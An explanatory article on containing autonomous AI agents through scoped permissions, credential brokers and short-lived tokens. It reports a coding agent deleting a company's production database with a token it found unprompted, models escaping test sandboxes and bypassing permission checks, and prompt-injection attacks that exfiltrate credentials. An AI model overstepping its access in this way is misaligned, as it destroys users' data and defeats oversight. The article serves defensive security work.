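# Limiting what autonomous AI agents can do in companies: capability grants, secrets handling, and budget and rate limits

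## What an agent can reach, and why instructions alone do not limit it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. Companies use agents to write and release software, change database records, send messages to customers and buy things, often without anyone checking an action before it takes effect. Limits on an agent can sit inside the model, as instructions and training, or outside it, in ordinary software and in the services the agent contacts. There are three kinds of outside limits: permissions that determine which actions an agent may take, arrangements that let it use passwords and keys without holding them, and caps on how much it may spend or do in a given time. Most of these ideas are decades older than language models, but they matter in a new way for agents because nobody writes down in advance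 what an agent will do next.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot delete a file or send an email by itself. An agent can do these things because it has a harness, the ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. At the start of a task, the harness gives the model the user's request, standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools, each with a short description and the inputs it needs. One tool might search the web, and another might run shell commands, the typed commands programmers use to operate a computer.

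The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, and the harness carries it out. If the action involves an outside service, the harness usually sends a request to that service's API (application programming interface, the set of requests a service accepts from other programs). The request must include a credential, which is a key, password or token that the service accepts as proof of the right to act. The service checks the credential, performs the action and returns a result. The harness adds the result, as text, to what the model has already read, and the model produces its next tool call. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops it.

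The service receives a request and a credential, but not the user's instructions or the model's reasoning. Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy, so a request with a valid token looks the same whether a person, a scheduled script or an agent sent it.

Text returned by a tool enters the same input as the user's instructions. Developers train models to give the two different weight, but no barrier separates them. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, placing instructions in text that an agent will read so that the agent follows them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an attacker's email with hidden text that tells the reader to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When a user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the email and,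 if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked.

An agent can reach more than its list of tools shows. An agent with a shell can usually read every file that its user account can read, and some of those files hold credentials. Each credential gives the agent whatever access the service allows its holder. To know what its agent could do, a company has to check which files the agent can read, which credentials they contain, and what each credential permits, and few companies do this before something goes wrong.

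### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms and similar businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting provider. About a day after the data loss, its founder, Jer Crane, published the order of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

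On Friday, April 24, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes on a copy of the system before they reach the live version, called the production environment. The agent found a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage, which nobody had asked it to do. The deletion required a token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

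Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service, but it turned out to give access to the whole Railway API, including the command that deletes volumes. The agent sent one request with the token and a volume's identifier, and the API deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database. By Crane's account, the whole thing took nine seconds.

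The deletion also removed the backups, because Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself. The newest copy PocketOS could find elsewhere was three months old, and Crane restored the service from that. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

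Railway recovered the deleted data, as Crane confirmed in an April 27 post quoted by Tom's Hardware. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, explains that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups. The deletion had cascaded through Railway's records, so backups looked unavailable on screen. The lasting harm was therefore about three days of disruption and a good deal of manual work, although for most of that time three months of records had seemed permanently lost.

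Railway also changed its API, so all deletions now wait 48 hours, and so does the removal of the backups. Before the incident, customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the web dashboard, but deletions through the API were immediate. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on April 13, an employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard and that API deletions were permanent, as the documentation stated.

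Nobody attacked PocketOS, and every component worked as built. The loss was possible because of what the agent could do, what it could pick up and use, and how much it could do before anyone could react.

The token's scope, meaning the actions and objects it covered, determined what the agent could do. Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so each gave full control. Abdelwahab listed account, workspace and project tokens, the last of which customers can restrict to a single environment, as well as a separate login scheme through which users grant permissions to outside apps. PocketOS's token was account-wide, and Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. If Abdelwahab's list is right, Crane overstated the case, and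 a token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion.

Crane's complaint about operations still holds, though. The account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab described none that permits changes to domains but not the deletion of volumes. With a project token for production, where a company's custom domains normally belong, the agent could well have deleted the same database. PocketOS wanted a capability grant, which is permission for one agent to perform a stated action on stated objects under stated conditions.

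The token was not part of the agent's task, and PocketOS had not given it to the agent, but had left it in a file the agent could read. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, so this had the same effect as giving it to the agent. A company can avoid this by keeping its real keys with a credential broker, a trusted component outside the agent's reach, so that the agent finds no working keys if it searches the files.

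Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is fast for a person but far too slow to stop a deletion that took nine seconds. A rate limit, which caps the number of requests or actions per unit of time, would not have saved the database either, because a single request destroyed it. Rate limits help contain an agent that takes many small actions, but a company needs a delay, an approval or a copy stored elsewhere to protect against one large action. Security engineers call the most damage that one compromised or mistaken agent can do its "blast radius", and Crane said the backups were in the same blast radius as the data.

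### Why rules and training set no ceiling

Cursor gives its agent a system prompt, and PocketOS had added safety rules for its own project. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible account from the transcript. The list is better evidence that the rules were available to the agent, and Crane confirms that they match Cursor's published language and the project's own rules.

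The rule that the agent quoted forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is the program developers use to track versions of their code. The rule's purpose clearly covered the deletion, which the agent's own explanation called far worse than the rule's examples, but its wording did not, because a request to Railway's API is not a git command. Whoever writes such rules has to either foresee the kinds of harm or rely on the model to generalise.

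Better wording would help only partly, because a written rule is text in the model's input that makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. Nothing in the harness checks the resulting tool call against the rule before carrying it out. Training changes the same probabilities by adjusting the model's weights. A permission check in Railway's API would block the deletion if the token did not cover volumes, regardless of what the model had read or how it had reasoned. Crane also argued that system prompts are advisory and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system.

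Since April, training has made models much less likely to overstep their limits. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Anthropic's September model as much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or go outside its boundaries. Anthropic has also tested its models for something close to the PocketOS failure. It put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by getting out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%.

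That is a steep fall, but 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is still more than fifty. The rate should be lower in an office, where most tasks have an honest solution. It could also be higher, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Training can also encourage a model to bypass access controls. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some training environments had rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that related habits had carried over to environments outside that training. It removed the faulty environments from future runs. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around broken permission checks or started further agents with their permission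 checks switched off. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, much as the agent at PocketOS was.

So far this section has covered agents that go wrong by themselves, but attackers can also cause failures through prompt injection. Anthropic reports that the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Fable 5.1 in 37 scenarios, using 1,804 attacks chosen from public competitions because they had worked against several models. The model ran without defences specific to injection. Single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker had a 1.0% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. In May 2026, Anthropic reported success rates for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, of about 0.1% on one attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts. The different numbers of attempts make it hard to infer a trend from the two sets of results.

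An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can become likely to succeed at least once over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In Gray Swan's test, five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs, so p is about 0.07%. The formula then gives 1.05% for 15 attempts, which agrees with the reported figure, and about 50% for 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, and most hostile emails will be cruder than attacks that had already won in a competition. But attackers copy what works, and Anthropic points out that one email can go to a thousand inboxes.

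A determined attacker succeeds much more often than 0.1% of the time. Gray Swan also built an automated attacker for coding tasks, trained it on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 56.9% of attempts. When Anthropic turned on its injection probes, which check tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction, the rate fell to 12.8%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, which is partly fair because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and a real one would rarely get 200 tries unnoticed.

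When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like risky cybersecurity work, a safety filter sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. With the probes off, every successful attack in those results came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A company that chooses a model for its robustness may therefore still be vulnerable through a weaker model that answers in its place.

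The best result in the same document is for agents that use a web browser. Anthropic combined the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls, and no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Zero successes in 1,100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to roughly 0.3%, by the usual rule of thumb and again assuming independent attempts. Both filters are pattern detectors and make errors. Like training, they make an attack less likely to succeed but don't limit the damage if one does.

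Limits enforced outside the model can also fail, because software has bugs. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user told Cursor's agent to run nothing and the agent went on to run commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading and planning. Still, an engineer can list the requests a token permits, test the refusals and permanently fix a faulty one, whereas no one can list the texts that might lead a model to delete a volume. Training is still useful alongside such checks, because if an agent is allowed to send email, no permission check can distinguish a ruinous email from a good one.

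### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Computer scientists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when many people shared one machine and none could vouch for all the programs on it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that security engineers still use.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Saltzer had stated this principle a year earlier in an article on the Multics operating system. For example, a token for managing web domains should only be able to change domains. The principle limits the harm from malicious programs, and also from errors and accidents such as the PocketOS deletion.

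Complete mediation requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. A bank's software meets this requirement if it checks a clerk's permission each time the clerk opens a customer's account record, not only when the clerk logs in each morning. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

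Railway's API did check the token on each request, so it met this requirement in the narrow sense. The token was valid for the account, and the API checked nothing else. Railway's 48-hour delay better illustrates what goes wrong when a safeguard covers only some paths, because it applied to people using the dashboard but not to a program that called the API directly. Railway now offers agents a separate connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and Abdelwahab writes that an agent therefore cannot go rogue. That holds only for agents that use this connection, since an agent that finds an old token in a file can still call the API directly.

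The phrase "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write in a system folder so that it could record usage statistics. When a user gave the name of the company's billing file as the place to put some output, the compiler overwrote that file. The user had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it could not detect that it was using its own permission for someone who lacked it.

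An agent that forwards a company's messages because of a hidden line in an email is a confused deputy. The agent at PocketOS was not, since no outsider was involved, and a narrower token would have protected the company without any drawback. The email agent, however, needs to read and send messages, so least privilege cannot take away either permission. Complete mediation does not help either, because every check succeeds. Hardy's remedy was to require the user to supply both a file's name and the right to write to it. The user did not have that right for the billing file. This remedy is harder to apply to an agent because the user's request and the attacker's text reach the model as one input, and nothing in the resulting tool call shows which of them led to it.

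## Keeping credentials out of the agent and adding them at the boundary

An attacker who misdirects an agent can make it use a credential on their behalf or send them a copy. A stolen copy often does more damage, because the attacker can keep using it from their own computer long after the agent has finished its task. A company can prevent attackers from stealing a copy this way by never giving the agent a working credential. The agent sends its requests without one, and a credential broker adds the credential at the execution boundary, where requests leave the agent's environment and trusted software takes over.

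### Where an agent's credentials leak

The most direct way to give an agent a key is to write it into the system prompt or paste it into the chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the key then becomes part of the model's input, which other software copies into the conversation history, execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, error reports and sometimes the code that the model writes. Most of these stores exist to keep text and make it searchable, so it is hard to find and delete every copy.

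If a key is in the prompt, a company that uses a provider's hosted model also sends the key to that provider with each call. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, transcripts persist until the customer deletes them, according to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*. It is safest to cancel any key that has been in a prompt and issue a new one.

Developers more often put a key in a configuration file or an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. An agent with a shell can still get the key, because the commands it runs can read the files and usually inherit the variables. The audit behind *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, found credentials in shell start-up files, in configuration files that every account on the machine could read, and in settings files in the agents' working folders.

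Many keys get into such files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that provides these tools, and it often needs a key for the service behind them. The security firm Trail of Bits reported in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) that the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took their keys from environment variables or command-line arguments, the text typed after a program's name. Other programs on the same machine can often read those arguments.

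Keys also leak through tool output. A token that a program prints for debugging ordinarily appears on a developer's screen or in a log file, but when an agent runs the program, the harness captures the printed text and adds it to the model's input. From there the token can reach all the places that a pasted key reaches, and an attacker can use a later prompt injection to try to extract it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured credential leaks in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular kinds of task. They sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and selected 3,156 that handled credentials suspiciously. They ran these in a sandbox with fake keys, each with a unique marker for tracing. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions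 in the material it read. After reviewing the results by hand, they counted 520 skills that exposed credentials, of which 83 were malicious and 437 were careless. Printed output caused 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless group, or 73.5%. One skill for Google's office software printed its current token and the token for obtaining new ones.

The leak may be rarer elsewhere. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) covers a different registry, where an automated code search flagged 2,511 skills (5.16%) that might print a secret. The researchers confirmed 22 leaks, and a random sample of the unclear cases suggested about 125 more. Together, these make up roughly 0.3% of all the skills searched, compared with about 2% for printed output in the marketplace sample. Part of the gap comes from method, since Chen and colleagues ran the code and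 could catch secrets that appear only at runtime.

Chen and colleagues also found 107 skills with keys written directly into the published files. Owners removed many of these keys after a warning, but the keys remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories.

### The February 2026 exercise

*How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which Anthropic tested its own staff and its coding agent, Claude Code. A researcher sent an employee what looked like a colleague's ordinary request to run a prepared prompt. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

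That is far higher than the success rate of around 0.1% that Anthropic reports for single prompt injections. Defences against injection look for instructions that depart from what the user wants. In the exercise, the user had typed the instruction, so the defences had nothing to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

Repeating one prompt 25 times measures how reliably that prompt works, but gives little evidence of how often such tricks succeed in general. Anthropic has also released several newer models since February. A more cautious model might refuse to send credentials anywhere, but developers have legitimate reasons to move keys between machines, and a model often cannot check whether a request is legitimate. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the agent's environment could have stopped the attack. The environment should have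 no access to the credentials file and should have egress controls, which are network rules that limit which outside addresses the agent can reach.

### How common static keys are

Many of the tools that agents use depend on static keys, which keep working until someone cancels them. The main alternative is OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application a limited token without revealing a password. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a survey for the security company Astrix, compares the two. Skverer collected 5,205 open-source MCP projects from GitHub and had a language model classify their README files, which explain how to set up a program.

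About 88% of the servers needed credentials. Some 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth, while the language model could not identify the type for another 26.4%. Static keys account for about 86% of the servers whose credential type was identified. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables. A README can be out of date, and the sample was skewed towards popular projects. Astrix also sells products for managing credentials, but its method is public and the gap between 53% and 8.5% is wide.

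Newer surveys cover how MCP servers check the programs that call them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55% required no credential, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used static tokens or keys. These figures describe the credentials that servers require from callers, while Skverer's 8.5% figure for OAuth describes the credentials that servers need for the services behind them, so the difference between the two OAuth figures doesn't show that its use has grown.

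Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records. A smaller audit, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers lacked OAuth. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth, and every one had at least one flaw in its OAuth implementation.

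### The rule against model access

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) state the strictest form of this principle in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*: "The Large Language Model MUST NOT have access to an agent's credentials". The rule also covers credentials for the tools and services the agent calls. They reason that a model with access could use the credentials, expose them, or disclose them because of a prompt injection. They also call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity.

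The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. People at Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI, Okta and other companies that build or secure agents wrote it. Capital letters in such documents mark an absolute requirement, but nobody is obliged to follow a draft, and the July version expires in January 2027.

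The rule applies to the model, and the same draft requires the agent as a whole to have its own credentials. A harness can therefore hold a key and still comply, provided the key never enters the model's input. This works for an agent whose only tools are a few fixed API calls that the harness makes itself. It fails if the model can also run shell commands on the harness's machine, because a command could read the key. Such an agent's credentials have to be kept where the shell cannot reach them.

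### Credential injection step by step

In credential injection, the broker is usually a proxy, a program that receives requests and passes them on. Before the agent starts, an operator stores the real key outside the sandbox and writes a rule for the proxy, specifying which destinations may receive the key and where in the request it belongs. The sandbox gets a placeholder, a meaningless string in the environment variable where programs expect to find the key. A request then goes through these steps:

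1. The agent runs a program that reads the placeholder and puts it in a request. The sandbox's network settings send the request to the proxy.
2. The proxy compares the destination with its rules. If no rule matches, it adds no credential, so an attacker's server would receive the placeholder at most. A separate egress control may block the request altogether.
3. If a rule matches, the proxy ends the encrypted connection so that it can read and change the request. Normally encryption prevents this. A program checks that a server has a certificate for its name, signed by an authority the program trusts. The proxy creates its own certificate for the destination's name, and the operator has set up the sandbox to trust the authority that signed it, so the program accepts the proxy as the destination.
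4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real credential, or overwrites the whole field that contains it.
5. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, to the real service, and forwards the request.
6. The service replies. The proxy searches the reply for the credential, removes it if it is there, and passes the rest to the agent.

The risk of leaking a key depends partly on where in the request the proxy replaces the placeholder. Most services expect the key in a header, one of the labelled fields at the top of a request, while the body carries content such as the text of a message. In Managed Agents, an operator can allow replacement in headers, the body or both. Both is the default. Anthropic describes headers alone as the narrower choice, because agents often assemble the body from material they are working with. If a hostile document got an agent to post its placeholder as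 a public comment on a permitted site, a proxy with body replacement on would publish the real key in the comment.

Removing secrets from the reply is the least reliable step. A service may return a key by accident, for instance in an error message that repeats the request's headers. *Manage credentials*, from the software company Docker, describes such a proxy for Docker's agent sandboxes. For user-defined secrets, the proxy looks for the original value and three common encodings of it. It can miss a secret that the service has split between fields, and it does not inspect messages on WebSocket connections, which stay open for two-way traffic.

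Managed Agents makes replacements only in outgoing requests, so if a program uses the stored secret to obtain a session token, the token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to obtain the session token themselves and store it in the vault.

### Opening a GitHub issue

Suppose a developer asks an agent in a Docker sandbox to open a GitHub issue about a bug. The developer has logged in on their own machine with gh, GitHub's command-line program, and has told Docker's proxy to get the token from it. The proxy runs gh on the developer's machine when it needs the token and keeps the token for 55 minutes by default.

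The model responds with a tool call for a shell command that runs a second copy of gh, inside the sandbox, with a title and a description of the bug. This copy has only a placeholder, such as "proxy-managed", instead of a token, and it sends the placeholder in the authorization header of its request to GitHub's API. The destination matches the proxy's rule for GitHub, so the proxy replaces the placeholder with the developer's token. GitHub creates the issue under the developer's name and returns its web address, which gh prints and the harness adds to the model's input.

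| Party | What it receives | Real token? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its provider | The task, the command and the new issue's address | No |
| Programs in the sandbox | The command, the placeholder and GitHub's reply | No |
| Proxy on the developer's machine | The full request and reply, and the token from gh | Yes |
| GitHub | The issue's text and a valid token | Yes |

If a hostile web page now persuades the agent to send its GitHub token to another site, that site receives the words "proxy-managed".

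Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested these properties on their company's own product in September 2026. They ran 16 probes, each with an expected result fixed in advance. A request to GitHub from inside the sandbox succeeded although the program had supplied no credential. The researchers then looked for the credential in environment variables and the usual file locations and didn't find it. They also sent requests to three public services that repeat whatever they receive, and no credential came back. A request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of a credential, so the proxy was not adding the GitHub key to requests to other destinations.

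All 16 probes gave the expected result. The successful GitHub call matters because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing. Still, 16 probes by a vendor's own staff show only that the mechanism works in ordinary conditions. They did not test redirects, for example, in which a permitted site's response directs the program to repeat its request at another address.

### How the designs differ

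Docker's proxy intercepts traffic, so gh works as if it were connected to GitHub directly. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes a different proxy gateway, which it calls Model A. The agent calls the broker at the broker's own address and presents a session token that only the broker accepts. The broker checks the token, adds the real credential, calls the service and returns the reply.

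*Caging the Agents* describes a working version in which a helper runs beside each agent in its own container (an isolated environment for running a program) and holds all the agent's keys. To call Anthropic's API, the agent sends its request to a local address, and the helper adds the key and forwards it. Because the agent calls the helper directly, the helper doesn't have to impersonate the service with a substitute certificate. This only works with programs that let the operator change the address they call, and some do not.

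Hartman judges that Model A isolates credentials better than the draft's other designs and works with any API. But each call takes two network trips, the proxy has to parse the format of every API it handles, and if the proxy fails, the agent loses access to all those APIs. Hartman therefore prefers to issue agents short-lived tokens and reserves Model A for services that cannot support them safely. The draft expired on September 30, 2026.

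According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the first version of Managed Agents kept the harness, the model's generated code, and the credentials in one container. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker who stole the tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered limiting what each token could do, but decided that this relied on guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. Instead, it moved the credentials out of the sandbox where the generated code ran, using two patterns.

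The first is for Git repositories. When a sandbox starts, the service uses a repository's access token to copy the code into it, and wires the token into the Git remote, the setting for where Git sends and fetches changes. The agent can then run the usual Git commands without handling the token. Anthropic's description leaves out how the wiring works. Developers often put a token directly in the remote's address, which Git stores as plain text in a file inside the repository, where an agent could read it. For the token to stay out of the agent's reach, as Anthropic says it does, the remote has to lead to something outside the sandbox that adds the token.

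For MCP tools, Anthropic keeps OAuth tokens in a vault behind a dedicated proxy. When Claude calls a tool, the proxy receives a token that identifies the session, looks up the matching credential in the vault and calls the outside service. Even the harness never receives the credential. This is tidier than replacing a placeholder, because the sandbox needs no fake key, but it covers only services that have an MCP server. Anthropic later added environment variables to its vaults for command-line programs, as it announced in *New in Claude Managed Agents*. These work much like Docker's, with a placeholder in the sandbox and a list of domains that may receive the real key.

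### Where replacement does not work

Replacing a placeholder works only if the program sends the secret itself over the network, and some login methods are designed to avoid sending it. One is SCRAM, which the PostgreSQL database supports. The server sends a random value, the client combines it with the password in a calculation that is impractical to reverse, and the server checks the result. Because the password never crosses the network, a client given a placeholder computes the wrong result, and the proxy finds no placeholder to replace.

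A small open-source tool, *sproxy (secure proxy)*, gets around this by acting as the database server. The agent's client logs in to sproxy with a token that is valid for one session. sproxy then logs in to the real database with the real password and relays the traffic. The proxy has to implement the database's own protocol, so each type of database needs its own version.

Signed requests cause a similar problem. Programs that call Amazon's cloud service, AWS, use a secret key to compute a signature over the contents of each request, and send the signature without the key. If the program has only a placeholder for the key, the signature is wrong, and Anthropic warns that its vaults do not support such programs. The proxy can sign the requests instead. In the gateway that Permit.io's *Credentials & Connections* describes, the proxy gets temporary credentials from AWS and signs each request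 after it leaves the agent.

SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to remote machines, also relies on signatures. Docker keeps the private key on the developer's machine and lets programs in the sandbox request signatures from it, so they can use the key but cannot copy it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) rejects this arrangement for its own broker because an agent that can request signatures freely is almost as powerful as one with the key. Instead, the broker logs in itself and runs only commands that fit an approved template. Existing scripts that use SSH directly therefore have to be changed.

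Some programs use certificate pinning and reject the proxy's certificate, because they accept only a particular certificate for a server, even if a trusted authority has signed another one. sproxy can let these connections through without decrypting them, but then it cannot add a credential, and the operator must either give the program a real key or do without the program. Other programs check a key's format at start-up and reject a placeholder that doesn't match. Docker lets users choose a placeholder that passes the check.

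Ordinary configuration mistakes are probably more common than any of these. One of the connections that Kenney and colleagues tested, to an economic data service, failed because the proxy put the key in a header and the service required it in the web address. No key leaked in that case, but an overly broad rule is more dangerous. Permit.io warns that a wildcard rule matching, for example, every address that begins with "api." allows the proxy to send the key to any of them.

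A nearby broker adds little delay. Jin and colleagues timed 500 web requests to a server on the same machine, and the median rose from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds with their broker in between. For SSH commands it rose from 7.470 to 7.678 milliseconds. A model takes far longer than that to produce a tool call. These figures exclude the trip to a broker in another data centre, which could add tens of milliseconds to each request, and do not cover how a shared broker performs when thousands of agents use it at once.

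### Theft and misuse

Credential injection stops an attacker from stealing the key, but the agent can still misuse the access the key gives. The proxy adds the credential to any request that matches its rule, whether the request resulted from the user's instructions, a model's mistake or text hidden in an email.

If PocketOS had given its agent access to Railway through a proxy that held the same account-wide token, Railway would have deleted the database just as quickly. The agent would have sent its deletion request with a placeholder, and the proxy would have replaced the placeholder with the token.

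Kenney and colleagues estimated how much their broker reduces various threats. They scored each threat by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, for prompt injection from 25 to 12, and for a connection with more access than it needs only from 20 to 15. These are the judgements of people who make the product, so the exact numbers mean little, but the order is convincing because a token that can write to a database can still do so when a proxy holds it.

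There is little experimental evidence on misuse. When Jin and colleagues prompted agents to reveal a web API key, the systems that held the key themselves revealed it every time, and the one behind their broker never did. The broker's design nearly guarantees this result, since an agent cannot reveal a key it does not have. They also prompted the agents to use credentials outside the permitted limits, but none did, even without a broker, so the test cannot show whether the broker would have helped.

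Preventing key theft still makes an attack easier to contain. An attacker without a copy of the key has to keep control of the agent and send every request through the proxy, where the company can log it. The company can also cut off access in one place. In Managed Agents, changing or deleting a credential takes effect in a running session without a restart. However, the broker holds all the keys, which makes it a target, and none of these protections work if the agent can find another credential that lets it bypass the broker.

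## Short-lived tokens and tokens tied to one holder

A proxy that adds credentials has to handle every request an agent makes. A broker can instead use its long-lived credential to obtain (or "mint") a weaker, temporary token and give it to the agent, which then calls the service directly. Hartman calls this design Model B and recommends it wherever a service can issue such tokens. The token should cover only what the current task needs and expire within seconds or minutes.

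The agent now has a working credential, which can leak in all the ways described for static keys, but a thief can do less with a stolen token if it is short-lived or tied to one holder.

### From request to expiry

Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, gives the example of an agent that looks after a company's cloud systems. It reads measurements from CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, queries a database, opens a ticket if something looks wrong, and alerts the engineers on Slack. Under Hartman's draft, it would read the measurements in nine steps:

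1. The agent writes a signed request that names the service, the action, the object, the reason and the lifetime it wants. The request refers to a short-lived certificate that identifies the agent's session.
2. The agent sends the request to the policy decision point, the component that decides whether an action is allowed.
3. The policy decision point compares the request with the company's rules and the agent's past behaviour. It approves routine requests automatically and refers riskier ones to a person. It must ignore the stated reason, because a compromised agent could write a persuasive one. The reason is there for investigators to read later.
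4. If the answer is yes, the policy decision point sends a signed approval to a separate component, the credential delivery point.
5. The credential delivery point takes the long-lived credential from a vault and uses it to obtain a temporary token from AWS.
6. It gives this token to the agent.
7. The agent calls CloudWatch directly with the token.
8. The token expires. The agent cannot renew it and has to prove its identity again to get another.
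9. The broker records the whole sequence in a log that its own components cannot alter.

Without a broker, this agent would hold credentials for all four services at once. Hartman writes that with a broker, an attacker who compromises the agent partway through its task gets a single read-only token and cannot reach the database or Slack, because the tokens for those do not exist yet. This holds if the attacker only copies the token. An attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection can make it request the other tokens, and the policy decision point would probably approve the requests, since all four services are part of the agent's normal work.

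### Lifetimes on the main platforms

The service issues the token, so it also decides how short the lifetime can be. Hartman names a minting method for each of four large platforms. The documentation from AWS and GitHub, together with Google Cloud's *Token types* and Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes*, gives these limits:

| Platform | Minting method | Shortest | Default | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
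| AWS | AssumeRole, a request to its Security Token Service | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 to 12 hours, depending on the role |
| Google Cloud | generateAccessToken, a request for a service account's token | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour, or 12 if the organisation allows it |
| Azure | Client credentials request to Microsoft Entra ID | 10 minutes | 60 to 90 minutes, chosen at random | Just under 24 hours |
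| GitHub | Installation access token for a GitHub App | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |

None of these platforms issues tokens that last only seconds. Hartman's CloudWatch example uses an AWS token that is valid for 60 seconds, but the shortest token AWS issues by this method lasts 15 minutes. A thief could therefore use a stolen token for 15 minutes on AWS and for an hour on GitHub.

On Azure, administrators set token lifetimes for an application or the whole organisation, so the broker cannot choose one for each task. damienbod (2026), in *Using configurable token lifetimes in Microsoft Entra ID, .NET and Microsoft Graph*, demonstrates the setting with an application that logs in with its own credentials, as Hartman's broker would. Administrators cannot change the lifetime for managed identities, the accounts that Azure maintains for customers' programs.

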